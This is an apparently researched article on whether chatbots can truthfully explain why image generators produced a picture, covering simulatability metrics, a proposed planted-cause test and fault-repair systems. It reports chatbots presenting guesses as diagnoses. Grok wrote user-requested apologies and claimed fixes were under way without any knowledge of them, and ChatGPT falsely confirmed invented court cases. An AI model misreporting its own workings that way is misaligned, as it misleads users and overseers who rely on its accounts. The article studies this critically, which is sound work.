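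A chatbot's knowledge of the product also goes out of date. A chatbot trained mostly on text from 2024 would assume that ChatGPT uses DALL-E 3 to generate images, and might recommend the sentence OpenAI once suggested to limit DALL-E 3's rewriting of prompts. ChatGPT has since changed image generators, and the old sentence may not have the same effect on the new ones. A chatbot with web search can look up the current design if the company has published it.

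The wording of a question can influence the answer. "Why did the generator ignore my instructions?" assumes that the generator ignored them, but the chat model may have changed them before the generator received them. In December 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, produced a sexualised image of two young girls. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that one user told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok wrote one that blamed a failure in safeguards. Others told it to write "a defiant non-apology", and it did. The instructions determined the attitude of each reply, so neither reply is evidence of what Grok or xAI thought about the image.

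Challenging a wrong answer doesn't necessarily help. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that chatbots often follow "you're exactly right, I got that wrong" with another error. The user's complaint indicates that the first diagnosis was unwelcome and perhaps false, but it rarely contains new information about the cause.

Part of the difficulty may come from how companies train chatbots. They commonly ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind people prefer. Someone comparing two explanations of a farm picture usually can't read the hidden prompt or rerun the generator, so they have to judge by how convincing each explanation sounds. Sarkar cites psychological research showing that extra information can make a request more persuasive even when it is irrelevant. If people rating answers respond similarly, they would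 prefer a detailed guess to an honest "I can't tell from this picture". It is unclear how much this affects explanations of images.

### Sarkar's argument about grounding

Sarkar would raise a more basic objection. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations behind the output, and a language model can't consult any of these while it writes its explanation. He concludes that the explanation cannot reflect the mechanism, "accurately or otherwise". He argues that this is true even when a single prompt asks for both the answer and the explanation, although asking for both may improve the answer.

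Sarkar's conclusion also holds for a picture from a separate generator if "reflect" means that the explanation derives from the particular computation that made the picture, but not if it means that the explanation matches what happened. A chatbot that had read OpenAI's documentation in 2024 could have correctly told a user that DALL-E 3's rewriting step had probably added the meadow, without any access to that run. Its information would have come from people who had examined the system and written down how it worked, and would have covered how the product usually behaves, not how this one picture was made.

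Sarkar accepts that ungrounded explanations can be useful. People mostly want to know whether an output is right, how to fix it and whether to trust it. He points out that when a language model writes a spreadsheet formula, explaining what the formula does is far more useful than explaining the network that wrote it. Similarly, "try taking out the words 'no people'" is good advice if it works, however the chatbot arrived at it.

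His own example of the danger is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes and that legal databases contained it. The lawyers could have searched those databases, but a user who is told that "the training data" caused a picture usually has no way to check, so a false diagnosis can last much longer.

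To limit the harm, Sarkar proposes that a chatbot asked to explain itself should first say that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer. For an image, the chatbot might say that it did not see how the generator made the picture, name a likely cause and suggest a way to check it. Sarkar also counts citations of web pages as true explanations, because they rely on something outside the model that a reader can check. By that standard, a chatbot that quotes the prompt the generator actually received gives a grounded explanation of at least one step.

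### Chatbots' accounts compared with developers' accounts

In June 2026, users found that chatbots would "restore" photographs that didn't exist. For Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, a reporter first asked ChatGPT for a restoration without attaching anything, and it kept pointing out that there was no image. When he uploaded a blank white picture, ChatGPT "restored" it into strange and sometimes disgusting scenes. He asked about the result, and it replied that because the upload had no recoverable content, the picture was "a hallucinated scene rather than a restoration". When he objected that it should have said so earlier, it agreed and described how it should have handled the request.

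ChatGPT's first reply was accurate but incomplete. The upload was blank, and a photograph with something in it would presumably have led to a different picture. But the word "hallucinated" names the fault without explaining why the system drew a scene instead of declining, or why the scene was so unpleasant. The blank upload alone can't explain this, because Gemini also received a blank white picture and just returned it. Gemini did invent pictures when the reporter attached nothing.

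The reporter guessed that the prompt combined an order to create an image with restrictions such as "no questions", which would discourage the chatbot from asking for the missing photograph. A user could at least test this guess by removing those restrictions and seeing what changes. Android Authority had asked Google and OpenAI for statements but had received none when it published, so neither the reporter's guess nor ChatGPT's reply could be checked against a developer's finding.

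A case from August 2025 allows a slightly better comparison, although it concerns an account suspension rather than an image. X briefly suspended Grok's account, and users asked Grok why. It told some that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, according to RTHK's *AI chatbot Grok left smarting by Gaza 'genocide' row* (2025), and gave others reasons that included technical bugs and X's policy on hateful conduct. BOOM found that the reasons also varied by language. In a French post, Grok blamed statistics about homicide and race, and in a Portuguese one it suggested bugs or mass reports. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". Musk had an interest in playing the episode down, and he never specified the error. But the reasons Grok gave can't all have been the main cause, and their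 variety suggests that it was guessing.

The images of January 2026 had more serious consequences, and several news organisations treated Grok's statements about them as admissions. CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and was "urgently fixing" them. xAI had been silent for days, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) noted, and the circulating apology was the one a user had asked Grok to write. X's safety team gave the first official response on 3 January. It blamed the people who had written the prompts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026).

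These two diagnoses are compatible, since an illegal image requires both a request and a system that doesn't block it. Grok's diagnosis was almost certain to be true, because if a generator produces an image that its safeguards should prevent, they have failed in some way. Anyone could have said so without knowing anything about xAI's systems. An informative diagnosis would have named the safeguard that failed, such as a filter on requests or a check on finished images.

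Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in mid-January the company announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The announcement supports the view that the earlier restrictions had been too weak, but it doesn't show that Grok had any information about a repair when its reply to a user on 2 January described one as under way.

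## How to test whether an explanation is correct

Developers rarely comment on a particular picture, so users usually have to judge the chatbot's explanation themselves. They tend to go by whether it sounds right, or they ask a second chatbot, but neither is a good test.

### Plausible explanations and agreeing chatbots

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people find accurate explanations more plausible. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers. People rated how plausible each explanation was, and the researchers separately measured its accuracy by how well it predicted the model's answers to related questions. Plausibility and accuracy were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.012. The raters partly agreed with one another (their ratings correlated at 0.388), so the ratings weren't random.

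In one example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader given that explanation would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. Although the explanation was reasonable given what people eat in Morocco, it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers related questions.

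Fluent writing is also a poor guide to whether an explanation of an image is correct. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (Hoang and Hasan, 2026) tested eight models that accept both images and text on causal questions about images. Seven scored between 6 and 8 for the quality of their written explanations, but below 2.5 for setting out the chain of causes explicitly. The eighth had almost no gap between the two scores. This is indirect evidence about diagnosis, because the questions weren't about how a generator had made the images.

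A second chatbot is a limited check on an explanation, because chatbots tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions.

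*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found the same problem in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. None of this research covered explanations of images. But chatbots presumably learned about image generators from much the same text, which may be the only reason two of them both name the training data as the cause.

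### Predicting what the target will do

A better test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the target will do when the input changes, as knowing the cause of an output should. An explanation's *counterfactual simulatability* is how well it supports such predictions. For example, a model might answer that eagles can fly and explain that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model.

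Chen and colleagues measured how well explanations predict a model's answers to related questions. For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten such questions. People judged what answer the explanation implied for each one, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it implied none. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model being explained gave the implied answer. It was about 80 per cent on yes-or-no factual questions, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

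Chen and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect a bad explanation by making the model argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent.

Precision doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted most of the answers without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measures this contribution. A predictor, which can be a person or a language model, sees the original question, the target's answer and the changed question, and predicts the target's answer to the changed question. It then predicts again with the explanation added. The rise in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*.

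A rise of ten percentage points means more when there was little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, it removes a third of the predictor's errors, so the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 0.33. A rise from 0.90 to 1.00 gives a normalised gain of 1, because no errors remain. A negative value means the explanation made the predictions worse. For 18 language models explaining their own answers, the normalised gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

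Even a perfect explanation may score below 1, because the target's answers vary from run to run. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would score 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B. Image generators would present the same problem, because their pictures vary with the seed. Predicting how many of thirty pictures will show a pasture, rather than what one picture will show, would reduce the problem.

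### When the gain misleads

The result depends on which counterfactuals the researchers choose. Mayne and colleagues warn that changing one thing at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how several causes combine, and that random edits often produce nonsense. Counterfactuals too far from the original question test things the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and its explanation is that a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. Predicting whether the model would also answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill requires knowing what weight it assigns to the bill, which the explanation doesn't mention.

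The gain in accuracy from an explanation also depends on the predictor. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 0.30 and a stronger one's by about 0.15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give self-explanations, whose confident, specific claims were often wrong, so they helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Gains are therefore comparable only when the predictor and the changed inputs are the same.

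An explanation can also improve predictions without naming the cause, which is a more serious problem for diagnosis. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones from unrelated models that had given the same answer. The replacements still improved predictions, with a normalised gain of 0.28 to 0.33, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the originals.

This could happen with images too, as in the farm pictures. The explanation "This generator prefers idyllic countryside" would have helped someone predict DALL-E 3's pictures of many kinds of farm, and would have failed only when someone switched off the prompt rewriting. A useful set of counterfactuals has to include cases like that.

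### Scoring predictions about pictures

Nobody can predict a picture exactly, so the method needs adapting. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for news summaries and medical advice, which can't be predicted exactly either. The researchers split each explanation into separate claims and checked each claim against a new output. For example, if a model said its summaries include the key event and any quotations, they looked for both in its summary of another article. In the human evaluation, 81 to 89 per cent of the expected items appeared in the news summaries, but only 51 to 59 per cent in the medical advice.

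For pictures, the predictor could forecast separate features, such as cows outdoors, a blue sky and a red barn, and someone could count how often each appears. Chen and colleagues suggest another approach, in which the predictor picks the target's real output from among fakes. The fakes would have to differ from the real output in what the explanation is about. If the explanation is about the pasture, some fakes should show cows in a barn.

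### Planting the cause

These methods measure how useful an explanation is. To test whether it identifies the real cause, researchers have to know what that cause is, and the simplest way is to introduce it themselves, as a *planted cause*.

To do this with pictures, researchers need an image generator they can run themselves, so that they control the prompt, the seed and the weights. Suppose it normally draws the cows indoors when asked for a dairy farm. In each trial, a random draw selects one of four ways to put them on pasture:

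- **Hidden rewrite.** An automatic step adds "on green pasture" to the user's request. In the other trials this step only rephrases the request.
- **Altered seed.** The researchers try many seeds with the ordinary prompt and use one of the few that produce a pasture.
- **Fine-tuned bias.** They train a copy of the generator further on pictures of cows outdoors, until it draws pasture by default.
- **Ambiguous user prompt.** The user asks for "a dairy farm where the cows can move freely", meaning a barn without stalls, and the generator draws a field.

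Researchers can fine-tune a specific bias into a model. *Beyond the Prompt* (Zheng and Fang, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers altered an image generator so that a prompt about a president writing a speech consistently produced a picture with a red tie, while unrelated prompts still produced normal pictures.

Ambiguity and bias are harder to separate, because a generator resolves an ambiguous prompt according to its biases. *CSF* (2026) describes a test with prompts that did not specify the kind of fruit. Changing only the scene substantially changed which fruits appeared in the 40 images generated for each scene. The trials with an ambiguous prompt should therefore use the unmodified generator. In those trials, removing the ambiguous phrase should make the barn reappear.

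The researchers also have to confirm that each planted cause works and that nothing else does. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as a cause if it changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as not a cause if it changes it by at most 15. They leave out anything in between. Here, removing the planted cause should reduce the share of pasture pictures by at least 50 points, while changing any of the other three things should change it by at most 15. In the seed trials, even a harmless change to the prompt can disturb a picture that depended on an unusual seed, so the researchers should keep only seeds that still produce a pasture after the other changes.

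Some trials should have no planted cause, to measure how often the diagnosing model reports one anyway. The user might ask for a sheep farm, which the unmodified generator nearly always draws on pasture, and then ask why the sheep are outdoors. The right answer is that nothing unusual happened. Sheep should also appear in trials with a planted cause, perhaps one that puts them in a barn, so that the model can't tell from the animal alone whether a cause was planted.

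Finally, the researchers should pair pictures that look alike but have different causes. One picture might show cows on grass because of a rewrite, and the other because of the seed. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, giving the same answer every time scores zero, and random guessing gets an average of one pair in 16 right.

The requests also need to be matched across trials. If only the ambiguous-prompt trials contained an odd phrase, the explainer could recognise them from the wording. Other trials should include phrases that look just as ambiguous but don't change the output when tested, such as "where the cows are comfortable".

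However, if two trials have the same request and exactly the same picture, no explainer can tell them apart from those alone. The pictures should match on the feature in question but keep any other traces of their causes. For instance, rewriting a prompt often adds several details at once, and a fine-tuned bias may reproduce the style of the pictures used in the extra training. A low score could still mean that the pictures contained no such traces. To check that the explainer understands the task, researchers can show it the rewritten prompt in some trials, where it should recognise the rewrite easily.

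### What the explainer sees and how to score it

In the basic version, called *transcript-only*, the explainer can only read the user's request and look at the picture. It doesn't see the rewritten prompt, the seed or the weights.

The explainer first answers "Why are the cows on pasture?" in its own words, as it would for a user. It then estimates the probability that anything unusual was responsible. Finally, it is given the list of four causes and divides 100 per cent among them. The cause with the highest probability counts as its answer. The list comes last because showing it earlier would suggest causes that the explainer might not have considered.

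Someone who doesn't know the planted cause should classify the free-text answers by rules set in advance. For example, "the training data" could count as a fine-tuned bias. "The AI interpreted your prompt in an idyllic way" fits both a rewrite and an ambiguous prompt, so it should count as no answer.

Several comparisons show what a score means:

- **A stock answer.** With four equally frequent causes, always naming the same one gets 25 per cent. If the causes are unequally frequent, the score to beat is the share of the commonest one.
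- **No image.** The explainer answers again, knowing that the picture is missing, and the researchers measure how far its accuracy falls. As *SelfThinker* (2026) notes, models can often answer standard test questions about images without looking at the image.
- **A swapped explanation.** A predictor receives the explanation from the matched trial, which suits the picture but was written for a different cause. If it helps as much as the real one, the explanations contain only general knowledge.
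- **Stated confidence.** About 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right. In early experiments with text, Mayne and colleagues found that higher stated confidence went with a larger simulatability gain. That may not carry over to pictures.

### A worked result

Suppose an explainer is tested on 200 trials with planted causes, 50 of each of four kinds, and names the right cause in 90, an accuracy of 45 per cent. Random guessing would get about 50 right, or 25 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 6, so 90 is very unlikely to be luck.

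The diagnosing model tends to name the user's prompt as the cause, which is clear from the results for each cause but not from the total. These figures are invented for illustration.

| Planted cause | Blames user's prompt | Blames rewrite | Blames bias | Blames seed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous prompt | 45 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| Hidden rewrite | 26 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Fine-tuned bias | 29 | 5 | 15 | 1 | 30% |
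| Altered seed | 32 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 20% |
| All trials | 132 | 31 | 24 | 13 | 45% |

The explainer named the user's prompt as the cause in 132 of the 200 trials and was right in only 45 of those (34 per cent), so its 90 per cent accuracy on ambiguous prompts is weak evidence that it can recognise them. When it named any other cause, it was right in 45 of 68 trials (66 per cent). Its answers carry some information about the causes, but it usually names the prompt by default.

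Making each cause equally frequent reveals an explainer's habit of blaming the prompt. If 90 of the 200 trials had used an ambiguous prompt, an explainer that blamed the prompt every time would also have scored 45 per cent.

Accuracy of 45 per cent may not help the user much. Suppose a reader has to predict whether the pasture will disappear after each of four changes: switching off the rewriting, using a new seed, restoring the original weights, and deleting the ambiguous phrase. Only one of them removes it, so a reader who always answers "it will stay" is right 75 per cent of the time. A reader who trusts a correct diagnosis gets all four right. One who trusts a wrong diagnosis gets two right, because the change they expect to work doesn't and another one does. With diagnoses that are right 45 per cent of the time, the reader's accuracy is

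0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725

The normalised gain is (0.725 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or −0.10. The explainer does much better than chance, but a reader who always believes its diagnoses makes slightly worse predictions than a reader with no explanation. The diagnoses would help that reader only if more than half of them were right.

A reader could allow for this if the explainer's stated confidence matched how often it was right. The Brier score measures how close the explainer's stated probabilities are to the truth. For each trial, it adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each cause and the correct value, which is 1 for the real cause and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. With four possible causes, an explainer that always gives each one 25 per cent scores 0.75. An explainer that is right 45 per cent of the time but always claims 90 per cent confidence,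 dividing the rest equally, does worse, averaging 0.97. If it claimed 45 per cent instead, it would average 0.70.

### Diagnosis or confabulation

No single answer can reveal a confabulation, but the pattern across many trials can.

| Measure | Suggests the explainer tracks the cause | Suggests confabulation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by cause | Above 25% for every cause | High for one cause and low for the rest |
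| Matched pairs | Both answers right in well over 1 pair in 16 | The same answer to both pictures |
| No planted cause | Usually reports nothing unusual | Often names a cause anyway |
| Image removed | Accuracy and confidence both fall | The same answers, just as confident |
| Swapped explanation | Predictions get worse | Predictions stay the same |
| Stated confidence | Close to accuracy | High whether right or wrong |

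No single row is conclusive. An explainer might stay accurate without the image because the request itself contained the evidence, such as an ambiguous phrase. An explainer that assigns every cause a 25 per cent probability scores no better than chance, but it isn't confabulating, because it doesn't present a guess as fact. Real explainers would probably show a mixture of results, as in the worked example.

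A good score would still apply only to planted causes, which may be easier to identify than natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for training language models to explain themselves. It gained 35 percentage points when researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but only 2 on more general questions. A similar gap could well appear with pictures, where several ordinary causes often act together.

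### The nearest published tests

No published study appears to have run this test on an image generator. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) studies a similar task. A model receives the user's prompt, a rewritten version and the resulting picture, and identifies which part of the rewrite caused a fault such as a wrong count or an ignored "no". It then revises the prompt. But the faults arise naturally, so there is no planted cause to compare the diagnosis with.

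Zheng and Fang planted six hidden concepts, such as a yellow wall or a top hat on Einstein, by having a language model work each one into ten versions of an ordinary prompt. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, made 50 pictures from each version. Seven search methods then received the original prompt and the pictures, and had to find ten words or word fragments that described what was missing from the prompt.

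A language model scored each word 1 if it named the hidden concept, 0.5 if it hinted at it and 0 if it was unrelated. The best method averaged 0.088, and two methods in which a language model proposed the words averaged 0.077. The scale makes these results look worse than they are, because a method that found one exact word and nine irrelevant ones would average only 0.1. But Zheng and Fang say the methods did not reliably recover the full concept.

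The study also found that words can match a picture without describing it. On ordinary photographs, the two methods whose words matched the pictures best, as measured by CLIP, found fewer relevant words than a method with a slightly poorer match. Similarly, an explanation can help with prediction without naming the cause. The study leaves open the main question about diagnosis, because the hidden concept always came from the prompt and no method had to choose between a rewrite, a seed and a bias as the cause.

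## Finding and repairing faults in generated images

Researchers have worked far more on finding faults in generated images than on explaining them, and they often call both "diagnosis". A vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) can detect that a picture has four cows instead of three without identifying what produced the fourth.

### Checking a picture claim by claim

Asking whether a picture matches its prompt gives one answer for many requirements, so the usual method splits the prompt into separate claims and turns each into a question about the picture. In *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use a version called Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG).

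Take the earlier request for "a dairy farm with three brown cows, a red tractor next to a blue barn, and no people". It contains about ten claims: the scene is a dairy farm, there are cows, there are three of them, they are brown, there is a tractor, it is red, there is a barn, it is blue, the tractor is next to the barn, and there are no people. The picture had four cows, a blue tractor, a red barn and a farmer. If the cows were brown, it satisfied six of the ten claims:

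score = claims satisfied / all claims = 6 / 10 = 0.6

Some claims depend on others. If the picture had no tractor, it would make no sense to ask what colour the tractor was, so DSG skips that question but still counts the claim as unmet. A missing tractor would therefore leave three claims unmet.

The unrequested meadow does not count against the image, because none of the questions is about a meadow. The same kind of check would miss DALL-E 3's pastures. The prompt "A dairy farm" leads to little more than the question of whether the picture shows a dairy farm, and a picture of cows on green grass passes. A check built from the prompt can completely miss an unwanted addition unless the prompt ruled it out.

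### How accurate the checkers are

In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) tested how well automatic checks agree with people. They listed 27 types of failure, including wrong counts, swapped colours, ignored negation and garbled text, and wrote 25 to 30 prompts by hand to provoke each one. Five openly available image generators produced over 3,750 pictures from these prompts. For each picture, a person recorded whether it contained the failure its prompt was meant to provoke.

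In the automatic check, a language model turns the prompt into questions, following a template for the type of failure being checked. For a prompt about apples and bananas, it asks how many of each there are. A vision-language model answers from the picture, and the language model compares the answer with the prompt. Hayes and colleagues found that for some failures the vision-language model did worse when it was also given the prompt, because it became more likely to say the picture was correct. The model also often missed distorted bodies, and sometimes explained them as optical illusions.

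Three open vision-language models matched the human labels 76.5 per cent (Molmo-72B), 75.5 per cent (InternVL3-78B) and 74.2 per cent (Pixtral-124B) of the time. According to the human labels, the generators failed about two-thirds of the time, so a checker that always reported a failure would be right on about 67 per cent of the full set. If the comparison used a similar mix of pictures, the models beat that checker by only seven to ten percentage points.

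Hayes and colleagues report near-human performance on counting several objects and on long text. But people judged that all five generators had failed on every prompt in both categories, so a system that always reported a failure would have matched their judgements perfectly. On selected prompts that at least one generator got right and at least one got wrong, the whole system agreed with people 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 57.7 per cent for VQAScore, an established measure of how well a picture fits its prompt.

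The system also gives a reason for each verdict, which Hayes and colleagues consider a major asset for diagnosing why generators fail. In their example, the system rejects an image of a welcome sign because the generator "has inaccurately rendered the long specific text", and it lists the wrong words. This describes the error precisely but doesn't explain why the generator garbled the text. The human labels recorded only whether the failure was present, so a false claim about its cause would not have lowered the system's score.

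### Saying where the fault is

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ImageDoctor*, compare their system to a doctor diagnosing a patient. ImageDoctor draws boxes around possible flaws in a picture, writes out its reasoning, then gives its final assessment. It scores the picture for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality, and produces separate heatmaps of the implausible regions and the regions that don't match the prompt. On a standard set of rated pictures, its scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with human scores, compared with 0.586 for the best earlier system.

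ImageDoctor locates flaws in a generated image and rates how bad they are, but it does not identify what caused them. In the last stage of training, Guo and colleagues rewarded it for boxes that covered the flawed regions and for scores and heatmaps close to the human ones. No part of the reward depended on whether its written reasoning was true.

*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents Structured Defect Grounding, a method that lists the defects in a generated image and explicitly asks for a "why" for each one. Each entry has a box around the defect, a type, a description that serves as the "why", and an importance score from 1 to 100. The type is either *artifact*, a visual flaw such as fused fingers, or *misalignment*, a mismatch with the prompt.

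To train and test the detector, 112 people marked defects in 30,096 pictures from four generators and briefly described each defect. The instructions required concrete visual evidence, such as "left hand has six fingers", so the descriptions explain why a region counts as defective. A claim about the cause, such as that the generator had seen too few clear photographs of hands, wouldn't have met the instructions.

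Zhang and colleagues scored a description only if the detector's box overlapped the right defect, and they based the score on its similarity to the reference description. They scored the boxes with F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect result. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the reference box was at least half the area the two covered together.

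| | Artifact boxes (F1) | Misalignment boxes (F1) | Artifact-free pictures correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.035 | 0.292 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.200 | 0.307 | 7.6% |
| Trained detector | 0.263 | 0.387 | 56.0% |
| People marking the pictures afresh | 0.278 | 0.409 | 77.4% |

The last column matters most to someone who asks a chatbot what is wrong with a picture. When the annotators had marked no artifact, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro still reported one about nine times out of ten. Neither model was trained on the annotators' standards, and some of the flaws they reported may have been real but too small for the annotators to mark. Even so, these models will usually report a fault when the question presupposes one. People also disagreed considerably about where the defects were, so the low box scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task.

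### Blaming part of the prompt

The visual-anchor method in *Seeing is Believing* comes closer to diagnosis, because its model has to blame part of the prompt. It works in six steps:

1. A language model expands the user's prompt without seeing a picture.
2. An image generator draws the expanded prompt. This first picture is the "visual anchor".
3. A vision-language model compares the picture with the user's original prompt. The researchers discard the example if there is no clear fault.
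4. If there is one, the model assigns it to one of six types, points to the evidence in the picture and explains which part of the expanded prompt caused it.
5. The model rewrites the expanded prompt to correct the fault, with instructions to leave the rest of the scene alone.
6. The generator draws the new prompt. The example survives only if a model judges that the fault is gone, the original request is intact and no new fault has appeared.

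About 55 to 65 per cent of the prompts produced a clear fault, and about 35 to 45 per cent passed the last step. At the midpoints of these ranges, roughly one repair in three failed.

The researchers use this procedure only to create training data for FaithRewriter, a small text-only model that they train to prefer the corrected prompts to the faulty ones. The finished rewriter outputs a new prompt but no explanation, so the published gains measure the quality of the prompts rather than the accuracy of the diagnoses.

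FaithRewriter clearly improved the images on the researchers' own test, in which Gemini 3 Pro answered questions about each one. The original prompts scored 62.1, a rewriter trained on text-only rewrites scored 68.8, and FaithRewriter scored 74.8. In a study with 62 participants, FaithRewriter's images had an average rank of 1.41 out of four, ahead of 2.36 for the text-only rewriter. The improvement was much smaller on GenEval, a public test, where FaithRewriter raised the score from 0.87 to 0.89 and the text-only rewriter raised it to 0.88.

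An *ablation* removes parts of a system to see how much each contributes. The one in *Seeing is Believing* used a different base model:

| Version of the rewriter | Score |
|---|---|
| Text-only rewriting | 66.4 |
| The rewriter also criticises its own prompt, without a picture | 66.5 |
| Revision after seeing the picture | 68.1 |
| Only revisions that passed the final check | 69.6 |
| Further training on pairs of good and bad prompts | 70.8 |

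Access to the picture clearly helped. But the third version was both given the picture and asked to explain the fault, so the ablation can't show whether the explanation also helped. A version that was given the picture and revised the prompt without naming a cause would separate the two effects. It would also be useful to test a version that attributed the fault to a randomly chosen phrase.

The rewrite is also a poor test of the stated cause. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes an aquarium "scaled to the size of a coffee table", and the picture generated after text-only rewriting contained an actual coffee table. The comparison is a likely cause. To test this, someone could replace "the size of a coffee table" with a measurement, change nothing else, and generate several pictures from each version. FaithRewriter's training procedure instead writes a revised prompt that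 adds explicit visual detail. If the coffee table disappears, the added detail may have removed it even if the comparison wasn't the cause.

### Matching the repair to the fault

Liu and colleagues observe that most systems respond to every fault by adding detail. Their system, TARA (Type-Aware Repair Allocation), uses different wording for different faults. It first generates an image from the user's prompt and checks the image claim by claim. Each failed claim belongs to a category, which a fixed table links to one of eight repairs.

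In the table, the repaired prompt for the fourth cow gives the exact number in both words and digits and describes the cows as separate and fully visible. For the blue tractor, the prompt has the colour directly before the noun and repeats it, as in "a bright red tractor, the tractor painted solid red". For garbled lettering, the prompt includes the exact words in quotation marks and specifies large, legible letters. The table has no repair for an unwanted object, such as the farmer in the doorway.

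TARA then writes several drafts of the new prompt. One adds general detail, another uses the wording matched to each fault, and a third keeps the original prompt and adds only a few short phrases. If the first picture was nearly right, with a score of at least 0.72, TARA can also keep the prompt and try a new seed. A language model combines the drafts into one prompt, and the generator makes one picture from it. TARA keeps the new picture only if it scores higher than the first.

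The table lists faults but not their causes. The tractor gets the same repair whether the text encoder mixed up the colours, an earlier rewriting step swapped them, or the random seed happened to give a bad result.

Liu and colleagues tested TARA with four generators on two collections of prompts, DSG and TIFA. It scored 76.4 on DSG and 85.4 on TIFA, compared with 70.8 and 82.8 for VisualPrompter, an earlier system that also analyses the picture but repairs all faults in much the same way. People judged that TARA's pictures matched the prompt better than the originals in 62 per cent of cases with one generator and 58 per cent with another. They preferred the originals in 18 and 20 per cent of cases, respectively.

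The model that decides whether TARA keeps a new picture also gives the final scores, which favours TARA. If the model wrongly passes a claim, TARA may keep the picture because of that mistake and then score higher for it. Liu and colleagues had four other models rescore the finished pictures. TARA stayed ahead on DSG, but its lead over VisualPrompter fell from 5.6 points to between 2.7 and 4.1.

In the ablation, the full system scored 82.8. The score fell by 3.8 points without the fault labels and the matched draft, and by 3.6 when the system kept every new picture, even if it was worse. It fell by 2.2 with a single rewrite instead of several drafts, and by 1.3 without a step that also repairs relations and actions involving missing objects. The 82.8 doesn't match the 76.4 in the main results, although the text describes both as covering all of DSG. A label on the ablation's chart lists only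 three of the ten sources of prompts, which might explain the difference.

Discarding bad redraws therefore helped about as much as matching the wording to the fault. TARA adopted the repaired picture in only 22.5 to 29.7 per cent of cases, depending on the type of fault. A system that discards failed repairs can produce better pictures overall even when most of its repairs fail.

### From a successful repair to a diagnosis

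Suppose a chatbot says that the fourth cow appeared because the prompt was vague about the number, then rewrites the prompt, and the next picture has three cows. The user will naturally conclude that the chatbot was right.

A successful repair is weaker evidence for the diagnosis if the picture would often have come out right anyway. Suppose the rewritten prompt produces three cows 80 per cent of the time if the diagnosis is correct, and the old prompt produces them in 40 per cent of new images. If the rewrite has no effect when the diagnosis is wrong, one success favours the diagnosis by 2 to 1. If any prompt with more detail would raise the 40 per cent to 60, the odds fall to 4 to 3.

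Hayes and colleagues propose generating pictures repeatedly until one passes their checker. This would repair many faults without any diagnosis. Flux, the best generator they tested, got the colours right on 93 per cent of the colour prompts but succeeded on none of the prompts for counting several objects. Regenerating a picture may therefore often fix a swapped colour, but it is less likely to fix a wrong count. This is only a rough guide, because the figures come from many different prompts rather than repeated attempts at the same one.

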